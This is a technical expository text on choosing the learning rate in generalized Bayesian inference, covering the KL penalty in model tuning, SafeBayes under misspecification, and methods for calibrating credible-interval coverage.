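If the tuned model is a rule for choosing responses, it is not obvious why it should choose at random. Economists usually assume that people rank gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values. McAlinn and Takanashi show that anyone who ranks decision rules this way can do as well by always choosing a single best action. Moving probability from a worse action to a better one raises the average, so randomizing is harmless only between actions that tie for best.

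A developer who wants a spread of responses must therefore care about something besides average reward. McAlinn and Takanashi represent this as a cost for departing from a default rule. The best rule q then minimizes

E_q[loss] + (1/η) D(q ‖ default),

which is the tuning objective with the sign reversed, β in place of 1/η, and the reference model as the default. β is the amount of reward the developer would give up to avoid one unit of divergence. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, the optimum at β = 2 gives the better response a probability of only 0.62. The developer accepts an average reward of 0.62 instead of 1 in order to reduce the divergence from 0.69 to 0.03.

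KL is one of many choices for D. It belongs to a large family, the f-divergences, which have the form Σ π(θ) φ(q(θ)/π(θ)), where π is the default and φ is convex with φ(1) = 0. Setting φ(t) = t log t gives KL. To choose among f-divergences, McAlinn and Takanashi require separability, which means that if a problem consists of two unrelated parts whose losses add, and the default treats the parts as independent, the best rule must do so too. They show that the penalty must then add across the parts, and state that KL is the only f-divergence that does this.

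That last statement is wrong. Gorban, Gorban and Judge (2010), in *Entropy*, list two f-divergences that are additive across independent systems, KL and KL with its arguments swapped. Any weighted average of the two is also additive. McAlinn and Takanashi's conclusion still holds, because separability also requires the best rule to split into independent parts, and with swapped KL it doesn't.

Suppose a model answers two unrelated questions, and the reference model is equally likely to give a good or a bad answer to each. A bad answer has a loss of 1, and β = 1. Under the usual KL penalty, the best rule answers each question well 73% of the time, regardless of the other. If the arguments of the KL divergence are swapped, the best rule answers the second question well 76% of the time after a good first answer but only 63% of the time after a bad one, so the penalty has linked the two questions.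 Under any f-divergence penalty, the best rule scales each option's default probability by a function of its total loss. Only an exponential function turns a sum of losses into a product of independent factors, and the usual KL penalty is the one that produces an exponential.

Separability is plausible for unrelated prompts. McAlinn and Takanashi warn that it can fail when the problem has global constraints, ranking losses or dependence over time. A developer has a global constraint if they want to limit the share of all requests that the model refuses, or if they want ten drafts that differ from one another. KL may still be convenient then, but this argument is no longer a reason to choose it over other divergences.

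### What each interpretation implies for β

When exp(r) is a real likelihood, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text, the belief interpretation requires β = 1.

However, for any β and any reward with an upper limit r_max, some likelihood makes the tuned model a posterior. If response y passes a test with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), the tuned model is exactly the posterior after a pass. With r_max = 1, responses with rewards 1 and 0 pass 100% and 61% of the time when β = 2, and 100% and 0.0045% of the time when β = 0.1. The belief interpretation therefore fixes β only if one of these tests describes something that actually happened.

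The Bradley–Terry model suggests β = 1 as a candidate, because that value describes one modeled rater picking a favorite from a very large number of samples. If the model of raters is right, the tuned model is an accurate belief about which response the rater picked. When raters reward flattery, that belief is still accurate but has the wrong target, and the theory of belief updating provides no way to detect this target mismatch. When feedback is misspecified, as when pooled ratings lead to lukewarm coffee, exp(r) does not describe any actual rater, so β = 1 also loses its justification.

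If the reward is only a score, β expresses a preference, and the developer has to calibrate it to a stated goal. Bissiri and colleagues observe that a single known shift in the odds is enough to fix the scale of a loss. A developer might decide that tuning should multiply a response's odds against a rival by five when its reward is two points higher. That gives β = 2/log 5, or about 1.24, but the factor of five is difficult to justify. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend that analysts report the loss and its units, the learning rate and how they chose it, and whether they interpret the result as a belief. For a tuned model, this would mean publishing the scale of the reward, the value of β, and the reason for choosing it.

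Maximizing the normalizing constant Z is not a valid way to choose β here. Z corresponds to the marginal likelihood, the probability a model gave the data before seeing them, which statisticians often use to compare models. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that outside the belief case Z is not evidence for anything, because adding a term that depends only on the data to the loss changes Z without changing the posterior. For the two responses with rewards 1 and 0, Z = (e^(1/β) + 1)/2, which is largest as β approaches zero. Subtracting 1 from both rewards gives Z = (1 + e^(−1/β))/2, which is largest as β goes to infinity. The tuned model at any given β is the same in both cases, so maximizing Z would make the choice of β depend on an arbitrary constant.

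### Should a good model choose at random?

When Korbak presented the Bayesian interpretation to other alignment researchers in 2022, they disagreed about whether the tuned model should be a posterior. One critic argued that a model should often converge on the single output that looks best given the information available to it. In the critic's view, someone who wants ten different drafts should reward variety directly, for example by asking for a solution on the assumption that the earlier attempts failed. The critic saw the penalty mainly as a practical way to keep the model exploring and to slow its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another commenter expected that any reasonable way of limiting how much the model changes would work, with or without an explicit penalty.

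Defenders of the penalty gave two reasons for it. One was that people may never be able to give good feedback on goals such as telling the truth, and staying close to existing text would then guard against optimizing bad feedback. The other was that some developers want a model that predicts the world well. For them, feedback should select a conditional version of the original predictor, and moving further than that would damage the predictor. Korbak suggested that the disagreement was partly about whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

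The critics are right that holding a belief is not a reason to act at random. In the earlier example, two responses passed a test with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, and their posterior probabilities at β = 1 were 0.75 and 0.25. Always guessing that the first response had passed would be right 75% of the time, but guessing in proportion to the posterior would be right only 62.5%.

But lowering β to remove the randomness is risky, because it also counts the feedback more times. In the example with the vague, careful and polished answers, a β near zero makes the model always give the polished answer, with a true reward of −4. At β = 1, the careful answer is the most probable, and always giving it would earn a true reward of 2, compared with 1.35 for sampling. A developer could therefore set β according to how much the feedback should count, then sharpen the whole distribution to reduce randomness.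 This is harder with long texts, where even the most probable string has a tiny probability and may not be typical of good answers.

These positions imply different values of β. For the critics, β can fall toward zero as feedback improves, which fits the recent practice of dropping the penalty when automatic checks supply the reward. Those who distrust the feedback would keep β positive, but its size should depend on how the feedback fails, which the Bayesian formula does not include. Only those who want a predictor arrive at a specific value, β = 1 with exp(r) as a real likelihood. The common DPO setting of 0.1 is far below that in Bradley–Terry units, and even β = 1 produces the right conditional predictor only if the likelihood is correct.

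## Why can discounting the evidence repair inference from a wrong model?

When a likelihood is wrong, ordinary Bayesian updating usually still settles on a particular answer. Let P* be the true distribution of the data and P_θ the distribution that the model predicts for parameter value θ. After n independent observations, the posterior is roughly proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−n KL(P* ‖ P_θ)).

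As n grows, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter, which minimizes this divergence and equals the true parameter if the model is correct.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a small example. An analyst assumes that a coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 80%, and starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the real chance is 60%, then 80% is the pseudo-true value, and the posterior eventually settles there.

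The posterior is often far too confident while data are still accumulating. Suppose the coin is fair, so that both candidates are equally wrong. After 100 tosses, heads and tails differ by ten or more about 37% of the time, and the analyst then believes one of the candidates at odds of at least a million to one. Errors also last longer than they would if one candidate were correct. If the real chance is 60%, the analyst still favors the 20% candidate after 50 tosses about 6% of the time, compared with less than once in a million if the real chance is 80%. A large model contains many bad candidates, and each has some chance of being favored by luck.

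The posterior therefore needs stronger conditions to concentrate on the pseudo-true parameter than it needs to concentrate on the truth when the model is correct. Even when it is centered correctly, its width is usually wrong. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that the posterior's intervals cover the pseudo-true value less often than they should.

### A regression that gets worse with more data

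Linear regression predicts a number Y by adding up multiples of other numbers, called covariates. The standard version assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance everywhere. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) use data that violate this assumption in a way that looks harmless.

For each data point in their main experiment, they toss a fair coin. On tails, they draw the covariates at random and set Y to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set Y and all the covariates to 0. These "easy" points lie exactly on the function that the analyst hopes to learn. The analyst averages over 51 models, which use from 0 to 50 covariates, with a prior that favors the simpler ones. The pseudo-true model uses the right four covariates with the right coefficients, and is wrong only in assuming a constant noise variance, which it sets to 1/40, the average of 0 and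 1/20.

In a control experiment with no easy points and a noise variance of 1/40 throughout, ordinary Bayes performed very well. With the easy points, the posterior moved to models with more and more covariates as the data accumulated. Up to about 100 points, ordinary Bayes had roughly three times the squared error of the best model, and it underestimated that error. It recovered with more data, but recovery took much longer when the analyst allowed 100 covariates instead of 50, a change that made no difference in the control experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that ordinary Bayes would never recover with unlimited covariates, though they stress that finite experiments can't prove this.

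In a second version of the experiment, the covariates are polynomials of a single number between −1 and 1, and the true curve is flat at zero. With 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0), ordinary Bayes fits a wavy curve that follows the noise. SafeBayes, a method for choosing η from the data, selects a value of about 0.4 and predicts well. Ordinary Bayes also predicts well if the analyst deletes the points at (0, 0), so adding these points makes its predictions worse even though they lie exactly on the true curve.

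An analyst who plotted these data would notice the pile of identical points. But a milder form of the problem remains when the easy points have some noise, with 1/25 the variance of the other points. A more careful choice of prior helped when half the points were easy but failed badly when three quarters were. There is little evidence from real data. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a preliminary report in which SafeBayes clearly beat ordinary Bayes on Seattle temperatures and London air pollution, and a thesis in which ordinary Bayes did somewhat better than a related method on most datasets.

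### How wrong models can predict well together

Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. On a fair coin, the 20% and 80% candidates both have an average log-loss of 0.92. An equal mixture of the two predicts heads with probability 0.5 and has a log-loss of only 0.69. The mixture does better than both candidates because it is a distribution that the model doesn't contain.

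Bayesian predictions are mixtures of this kind, weighted by the posterior. Andrew Barron showed in 1998 that their expected total log-loss exceeds that of the pseudo-true parameter by at most a small term, even when the model is wrong. The posterior normally meets this bound by concentrating near the pseudo-true parameter. It can also meet it by combining distributions that are individually much worse but closer to the truth when mixed. Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when a mixture has lower log-loss on the observed data than the best single distribution, because lower log-loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

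In the regression experiment, the mixture gains at the easy points because its variance there is much smaller than 1/40, which gives the exact zeros a very high probability density. At the other points its average prediction is wrong, but it loses less there than it gains at the easy points. The mixture captures the uneven noise, which no single model in the set can do, but it fits the wrong curve.

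Low log-loss normally goes with low squared error. For any single Gaussian model with noise variance σ²,

expected log-loss = expected squared error / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²),

so at a given σ² the two rise and fall together. No such formula holds for mixtures.

Hypercompression is also a sign that the model or prior is wrong. If both were correct, the Bayesian mixture would have a probability of at most e^(−K) of beating a parameter drawn from the prior by K units of log-loss. In one run of the experiment, the lead passed 30 units by about the 90th point, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion under a correct model and prior.

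Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification benign if no mixture is closer to the truth than the best single distribution, and bad otherwise. By this definition, pooled preference data can be a bad case. Suppose half of all raters score responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half score them at 0, 2 and 0. Together they split evenly between A and B, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time and A to C only 74%. A single Bradley–Terry reward that ties A with B must give both the same chance of beating C, while an equal mixture of the two rewards fits all three pairs exactly. Hypercompression is therefore possible for a Bayesian reward model, although this example doesn't show how much harm it would do. Developers who keep only the best-fitting scores avoid mixtures but can still overfit. In the polynomial experiment, the best-fitting curve overfitted even more than ordinary Bayes.

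### How a small power makes the model correct

Grünwald and van Ommen show that, for a small enough η, the power posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model, one that contains the truth. Write f* for the true density and θ̃ for the pseudo-true parameter. The new model assigns to each θ the density

f*(x, y) × [f(y|x, θ) / f(y|x, θ̃)]^η.

At θ = θ̃ the ratio is 1, which leaves the true density f*. Because f* and the ratio's denominator are the same for every θ, they cancel in Bayes' rule. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times f(y|x, θ)^η, which can be computed without knowing f*.

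The argument works only if these densities are real probabilities, which means that for each θ they must add up to no more than 1. (Any shortfall can go to an imaginary outcome that never occurs.) For the coin with a 60% chance of heads, the pseudo-true value is 0.8, and the total for the other candidate is

0.6 × (0.2/0.8)^η + 0.4 × (0.8/0.2)^η.

At η = 1 this is 1.75, which is too large. It falls to 1 at η ≈ 0.29, where each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4. An analyst would use the same odds to compare a 60% coin with a 40% coin, and the real coin is the 60% one. After 30 heads and 20 tails, the odds for the better candidate are about a million to one under ordinary Bayes and 58 to 1 under the discounted posterior.

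Since the new model is correct, the standard convergence theorems apply, and the posterior concentrates on θ̃ as long as the prior puts enough probability near it. But convergence takes longer by a factor of about 1/η.

In the coin example, the discount changes only the analyst's confidence, because the prior treats both candidates equally. In the regression it also changes the predictions, because the prior favors small coefficients. For a fixed set of covariates and the prior in the main experiment, the posterior mean is the set of coefficients b that minimizes

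Σ(y − x·b)² + (1/η) Σb².

This is ridge regression, a common way to limit overfitting. Lowering η from 1 to 0.4 raises the penalty's weight, 1/η, from 1 to 2.5. This weight acts like β, except that it keeps coefficients near zero rather than the model near a reference.

### SafeBayes

The largest safe η depends on the unknown truth, so the analyst has to estimate it. Grünwald proposed SafeBayes for this purpose in 2012. It has four steps:

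1. Choose a grid of values for η. The main experiment uses 25 values, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For one value of η, go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the power posterior from all the earlier points.
3. Compute the log-loss that each θ incurs on the new point, average these losses over the posterior, and add the result to a running total.
4. Repeat this for every η on the grid and select the one with the smallest total. In a tie, select the largest.

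The third step prevents hypercompression from influencing the choice by averaging the losses of individual parameters, whereas ordinary Bayes takes the loss of the averaged prediction. For a fair coin and an equal posterior on the 20% and 80% candidates, the SafeBayes loss is 0.92 instead of 0.69. No single parameter has a lower expected log-loss than the pseudo-true one, so the total loss stays low only if the posterior is concentrated on parameters that are nearly as good.

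Empirical Bayes, a more familiar method, selects the η that makes the observed data most probable. This is equivalent to minimizing the mixture's total log-loss, so it favors values of η that produce hypercompression. In a ridge version of the experiment with all 50 covariates, empirical Bayes regularized far too little and failed badly, but it was the best method on every measure when the model was correct.

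Grünwald and van Ommen tried choosing η by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. With the mixture's log-loss, it failed for the same reason as empirical Bayes. With squared error, it predicted about as well as SafeBayes, though its estimates of its own accuracy were slightly worse. The loss mattered more than the choice between cross-validation and a sequential test. They also used cross-validation to choose the number of covariates at η = 1. With fewer than 150 data points, no version came close to SafeBayes. With more data, tenfold cross-validation found the right number, but leaving out one point at a time often still selected too many.

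SafeBayes helps when the goal is a low log-loss for individual parameters, or any other goal for which the pseudo-true parameter is a good choice. In linear regression, these other goals are a low squared error and an accurate estimate of that error. SafeBayes does not help lower the log-loss of the mixture, so η = 1 is the better choice for someone who only wants to compress data or give the next outcome a high probability.

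A second version of SafeBayes scores the posterior's mean parameter instead of averaging the score over the posterior. It had lower squared error in the ridge experiment but was underconfident. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) found the original version better in its examples. Both versions can give a different η if the analyst reorders the data, which is awkward for data with no natural order.

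The theory also covers less than the experiments do. Grünwald's convergence theorem requires the ratio between any two densities in the model to be bounded, a condition that Gaussian regression violates. The theorem also applies to an average of the posteriors computed after each data point, not to the final posterior. In a supplement to the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen concede that relying on SafeBayes outside these conditions takes a leap of faith.

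### Conditioning on data close to those observed

Miller and Dunson justify a power below 1 differently. They suppose that the model generated some ideal data and that the analyst sees a slightly corrupted copy. Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on the ideal data being identical to the copy, which is false. They instead condition on the ideal data lying within a distance R of the copy, measured by the KL divergence between the frequencies in the two datasets.

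The analyst rarely knows R, so they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The probability that R exceeds a distance d is then exp(−αd). In a large sample, the frequencies in the ideal data are close to P_θ, so each θ receives a weight of about exp(−α KL(observed frequencies ‖ P_θ)). Apart from a constant, this is the likelihood raised to the power α/n. That power would exceed 1 in small samples, so Miller and Dunson allow for chance variation in the ideal data and arrive at

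η = 1/(1 + n/α).

The n observations then count as n/(1 + n/α) observations, which approaches α but never exceeds it. Roughly, α is the largest sample in which the analyst would expect the model's flaws to go unnoticed. The table compares α = 500 with a fixed power of 0.4, the value SafeBayes chose in the polynomial example.

| Observations | Power at α = 500 | Count as | Count as, at a fixed power of 0.4 |
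|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 83 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.048 | 476 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 500 | 400,000 |

Under a fixed power, the posterior can still concentrate on the pseudo-true parameter as data accumulate, whereas Miller and Dunson's posterior never does. They consider this appropriate because more data of the same kind can't reveal the effect of the corruption.

In one of their tests, each value in a time series depends on the previous four values, plus noise and a small periodic disturbance that the model can't represent. With 10,000 observations, ordinary Bayes strongly favors models that use many more than four previous values. Their method puts most of the probability on four for any α between about 100 and 1,200, so a rough guess at α is good enough. In another test, a regression on a slightly curved relationship, they used their knowledge of the true curve to set α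 to 50, which they admit is "cheating". Their 95% intervals contained all six true coefficients, while the intervals from ordinary Bayes missed three by a wide margin. Some of their intervals were much wider than necessary.

The method has no general guarantee. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and Lai, 2026) found it robust in many experiments but reports that it can fail in simple situations. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) proves that the posterior mean stops following the usual bell-shaped distribution once the power falls to about 1/√n. Around that point, the prior shifts the mean by as much as the sampling error does. With α = 500, Miller and Dunson's power reaches this threshold at about 250,000 observations.

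### What discounting cannot move

Raising the likelihood to a power η multiplies every parameter's average log-likelihood by the same number, so the pseudo-true parameter is the same at every positive η. Discounting can help the posterior concentrate around that parameter or keep it near the prior, but it can't give the posterior a better parameter to converge to.

In the regression experiment, converging to the pseudo-true model was desirable because it contained the correct coefficients. Often, though, the pseudo-true parameter is not what the analyst wants. If the earlier waits of 1, 2 and 9 minutes are equally common and the analyst wants the median, 2, a Gaussian model still converges to the mean, 4, at every η. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend using generalized Bayes with the absolute error as the loss and setting η with SafeBayes.

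Preference data have the same limit. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the pseudo-true score gap is 0.41 in favor of flattery. With 100 comparisons and a standard normal prior on the gap, ordinary Bayes estimates it at 0.39. Setting η = 0.04 lowers the estimate to 0.20, but 10,000 comparisons at the same η raise it to 0.40. Miller and Dunson's rule with α = 4 would keep it near 0.20 however many comparisons were collected. The rule would shrink the estimated gap just as much if the 60% had preferred the honest answer.

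## How can the learning rate be calibrated so that stated uncertainty is right?

A wrong model often gives the posterior the wrong width, and changing the learning rate η can help correct it. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, argue that controlling this width is the learning rate's primary role. Statisticians judge the width by the coverage of credible intervals. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior probability, and its coverage is how often such intervals would contain the pseudo-true parameter over many repetitions of the study. When coverage is well below 95%, the analyst is claiming more certainty than the data support.

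### Why a wrong model gives the wrong width

Suppose an analyst estimates an average, θ, from 100 measurements and assumes that their variance around θ is 1, when it is really 4. This mistake doesn't bias the estimate, because the pseudo-true value of θ is still the real average. But with a vague prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the mean of 100 measurements really varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 from one dataset to the next. The 95% interval extends 0.196 on either side of the estimate and contains the real average only 67% of the time. Collecting more measurements doesn't raise this percentage, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

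The general version needs two quantities, J and K. Take the loss of a parameter value on one observation to be minus its log-likelihood. J is the average curvature of this loss at the pseudo-true parameter, so it measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away. K is the variance of the loss's slope at the same point, from one observation to the next. With n independent observations and n large,

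posterior covariance ≈ J⁻¹ / (ηn),

covariance of the estimate across datasets ≈ J⁻¹ K J⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance, because K lies between two copies of J⁻¹. With several parameters, J and K are matrices. If the model is correct, J equals K, and the two expressions agree at η = 1. In the example, J is 1 and K is 4, so the expressions agree at η = J/K = 0.25. The 100 measurements then count as 25, the interval extends 0.392 to either side, and its coverage is 95%.

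The analyst doesn't know the real variance, so the right η has to come from the data.

### Matching information, matching a bootstrap, or testing coverage

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, choose η so that the expected information gain from one observation is the same as it would be under a correct model. They measure the gain by comparing the slopes of the log prior and the log posterior, squaring the difference, and averaging over the prior. Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies that difference by η, so the gain from an observation x is η²Δ(x), where

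Δ(x) = ∫ p(θ) [∂ log f(x; θ)/∂θ]² dθ.

Here p is the prior and f is the model's density. Setting the two expected gains equal gives

η² = E_model[Δ(x)] / E_truth[Δ(x)],

where the top average uses data from the best-fitting model and the bottom one uses the real data.

In the example, the slope of the log-likelihood is x − θ, so Δ(x) is the squared distance from x to θ, averaged over the prior. Let m be the prior's mean squared distance from the real average. The top of the fraction is then 1 + m and the bottom is 4 + m, so

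η = √((1 + m)/(4 + m)).

With m = 1, η is √(2/5), or about 0.63, and the interval's coverage is 78%. The prior affects the result because Δ averages the slope over every value the prior allows, including values far from the real average. The vaguer the prior, the more these distances outweigh the difference between 1 and 4. At m = 100, η is 0.985, which is almost no correction. Even a prior concentrated exactly on the real average gives 0.5, twice the right value, because the information gain is proportional to η² while the posterior's precision is proportional to η.

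Holmes and Walker aimed for equal information and did not promise correct coverage. In their illustration, they generated 1,000 counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44, then fitted a Poisson model, in which the mean and variance must be equal. With the prior they used, their formula gives an η of about 0.68, well above the 0.23 that correct coverage would require.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, start from a different comparison. They give each observation a random weight, find the parameter that minimizes the weighted loss, and repeat this many times with new weights. They show that the resulting collection of parameters is itself a Bayesian posterior, for an analyst who assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution and wants only the parameter with the lowest expected loss. In large samples its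 covariance is the sandwich covariance. They then choose η so that the power posterior matches this collection in total Fisher information, which in large samples is the sum of the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix:

η = tr(J K⁻¹ J) / tr(J),

where tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one parameter the formula reduces to J/K, so it gives 0.25 in the example. The prior plays no part. The method is also cheap, because the analyst needs only the best-fitting parameter and estimates of J and K at that point.

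The third approach tests coverage directly. Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, propose an algorithm with four steps:

1. Find the best-fitting parameter for the real dataset and treat it as the truth.
2. Create many new datasets of the same size by drawing observations from the real one with replacement, a procedure called the bootstrap.
3. At the current η, compute the power posterior and its 95% region for each new dataset, and count how many of the regions contain the parameter from step 1.
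4. Lower η if the share is below 95% and raise it if the share is above, then return to step 3. Make the adjustments smaller each time, until η settles.

In the example, about 67% of the intervals contain the target at η = 1, so the algorithm lowers η to roughly 0.25. To do this, it has to compute a separate posterior for every bootstrap dataset at every value of η it tries. Onizuka (2026) points out in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* that an analyst who wants 80% regions has to run the algorithm again and may get a different posterior for the same data.

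### How the methods compare when the model is wrong

In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin tested these three methods and SafeBayes, which chooses η by the predictive loss of individual parameters. Their hardest regression has four covariates. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.01 where the first covariate is in its lowest 5%, 0.1 in the middle 90%, and 1 in the top 5%, but the analyst's model assumes it is constant. The table gives the average η and the coverage of joint 95% regions for the four coefficients over 1,000 simulated datasets.

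| Method | η, 100 observations | Coverage | η, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Only bootstrap calibration reached the stated coverage. The formula that is exact for a single average did worst, because it set η above 1 and narrowed a posterior that was already too narrow. The choice of method did not visibly affect the accuracy of the estimates, as one would expect if η mainly controls spread. In the mildest version of the experiment, with standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, all four methods gave an η close to 1 and coverage of 94% or 95% at 400 observations.

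Heavy-tailed noise caused much less trouble. Wu and Martin drew the errors from Student's t distributions with 5, 4 or 3 degrees of freedom, which produce occasional very large errors. Three of the methods had coverage of 94–97% in every setting, with η between 0.86 and 1. The method of Lyddon and colleagues again set η too high, and its coverage ranged from 81% to 94%. The other three probably did well because these errors, though not normal, have the same variance everywhere. The regression estimates that variance from the data, so the ordinary standard errors of the coefficients are already about right.

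In Wu and Martin's third test, no learning rate helped. The task was to estimate how much a diagnostic measure, such as blood pressure, has to improve before patients feel better. They define this as the cutoff that best separates patients who report feeling better from those who don't. They estimated it with a logistic model, in which the chance of feeling better rises along a single S-shaped curve, and took the cutoff to be the point where the curve crosses 50%. In the most extreme version of the test, the real chance rises in two separate steps, around 5 and around 9. Coverage was between 73% and 75% for all four methods with 100 patients, and between 23% and 29% with 400. Coverage fell because the best-fitting logistic curve crosses 50% in the wrong place, and more data concentrate the posterior there.

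Wu and Martin then replaced the logistic model with a loss that counts the patients a given cutoff misclassifies. The generalized Bayes posterior is the prior times exp(−η × number of errors). Setting η by bootstrap calibration gave coverage of 96–97% at every sample size. The methods of Holmes and Walker and of Lyddon and colleagues don't apply here because they require derivatives of the loss, and an error count has no useful ones. SafeBayes set η to about 0.96, and its coverage fell from 80% with 100 patients to 62% with 400.

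The honest intervals were wide, with an average length of 1.95 for 400 patients, compared with 0.69 for the calibrated logistic model. Estimating the right quantity from the error count was also less accurate when data were scarce. With 100 patients, the mean squared error was 0.55, against 0.35 for the logistic model, but with 400 it was lower, at 0.19 against 0.25. Estimating the right quantity was possible only because the patients' reports contained the information that the logistic model had distorted.

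### Why one number can't correct a whole matrix

With one parameter, some η always makes the posterior variance equal to the sampling variance. With several parameters, the two covariance matrices can agree only if K is a multiple of J. A covariance matrix for four coefficients has ten separate entries, and changing η scales all ten by the same factor. It therefore can't widen the interval for one coefficient without widening the others, or change the correlations between coefficients.

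In an example from Onizuka, an analyst estimates two independent averages and assumes a variance of 1 for both, but the real variances are 1 and 5. The right η is 1 for the first average and 0.2 for the second. Lyddon and colleagues' formula gives the mean of the two, 0.6, while Onizuka's method, explained below, gives 0.33. The table shows the coverage that each choice implies in large samples.

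| η | Source | Coverage, variance 1 | Coverage, variance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary Bayes | 95% | 62% |
| 0.6 | Lyddon and colleagues | 99% | 74% |
| 0.33 | Onizuka | 99.9% | 87% |
| 0.2 | Right for the second average | Over 99.9% | 95% |

No row has the right coverage for both averages. The example also helps explain why Lyddon and colleagues' formula did poorly in the regression with uneven noise. The formula averages precisions, so it depends mostly on the quantities that the data determine most precisely and only a little on the coefficient that needs a low η. Errors in estimating K⁻¹ from a small sample probably add to the problem, since the average η fell from 2.45 to 1.25 as the sample grew.

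*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a misspecified model of two interacting counts. Multiplying a calibrated η by up to 4 caused substantial undercoverage, and the interaction parameter was generally the most sensitive.

Onizuka's method accepts that the match will be imperfect and looks for the closest one. It compares the normal approximation to the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich covariance. The distance between them is a weighted Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the slopes of their log densities, with a matrix M that sets how much each direction counts. The η that minimizes this distance is

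η = tr(JM) / tr(KM).

The simplest choice of M, the identity matrix, gives tr(J)/tr(K), which is 2/6 in the example with two averages. Onizuka proves that this value is never larger than the one from Lyddon and colleagues' formula, which corresponds to a more complicated M. In a simulated regression with uneven noise and 100 observations, coverage was 92% with Onizuka's rate and 45% with Lyddon and colleagues' rate. On the sale prices of 88 houses near Boston, Onizuka's method took 0.2 seconds, including posterior sampling, and bootstrap calibration took 132 seconds. They chose rates of 0.71 and 0.55, respectively. Onizuka's formula is guaranteed to find the right rate if the loss is a correct negative log-likelihood apart from its scale. Otherwise it finds a compromise, and coverage for any particular parameter can still be wrong.

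### Calibrating for one quantity

Another response is to calibrate only the one quantity the analyst cares about. Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, calls this quantity g, which could be a single coefficient or the difference between two. In the example with two averages, the right η is 1 if g is the first average, 0.2 if it is the second, and 0.33 if it is their sum.

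Tanaka estimates the sampling variance of g without any bootstrap datasets. If observation i counted slightly more, the posterior mean of g would change at the rate −η Cov(g, ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that observation and the covariance is over the posterior. An analyst can compute all n of these rates from one set of posterior draws. The sum of their squared deviations from their mean, W, estimates how much the posterior mean would vary from dataset to dataset. (Statisticians call this calculation the infinitesimal jackknife.) If U is the posterior variance of g, the update is

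new η = old η × U/W.

In the example of 100 measurements, U is about 0.01 and W is about 0.04 at η = 1, so one update changes η to 0.25. Sampling again at the new η gives the final posterior.

Tanaka proves that the coverage of intervals for g approaches the stated level as data accumulate, under regularity conditions that allow losses with sharp corners, such as the absolute error. Onizuka's formula is hard to apply to such losses because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even though the average loss is curved. The proof does not cover small samples or quantities other than g.

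In Tanaka's simulated regression with uneven noise, the target was the first coefficient, for which the right η is about 0.27. As the number of observations rose from 100 to 800, coverage rose from 54% to 68% with the formula of Lyddon and colleagues, from 93% to 96% with Tanaka's method, and from 91% to 95% with bootstrap calibration. It stayed near 80% with Onizuka's simplest formula. Onizuka's formula did as well as Tanaka's method once Tanaka chose M to match the first coefficient, so most of the improvement came from specifying the target in advance. In a median regression with 100 observations, bootstrap calibration was still better, with 95% coverage compared with 90% for Tanaka's method.

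Tanaka's method needs two posterior fits, while bootstrap calibration needed about 1,000 to 10,000 in these experiments. Tanaka's method saved proportionally less time, and bootstrap calibration was faster at 800 observations in the uneven-noise regression because each of its fits ran so quickly.

Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, keeps the bootstrap test but avoids most of the fitting. Instead of drawing new datasets, Sugasawa gives the observations random weights wᵢ from a Dirichlet distribution, scaled so that they sum to n. The method then reuses one set of posterior draws, made at a rate η₀, and multiplies the importance of each draw θ by

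exp(−Σ (ηwᵢ − η₀) ℓᵢ(θ)).

The reweighted draws approximate the posterior that a new fit would produce. When a few draws have most of the weight, the algorithm samples a new set.

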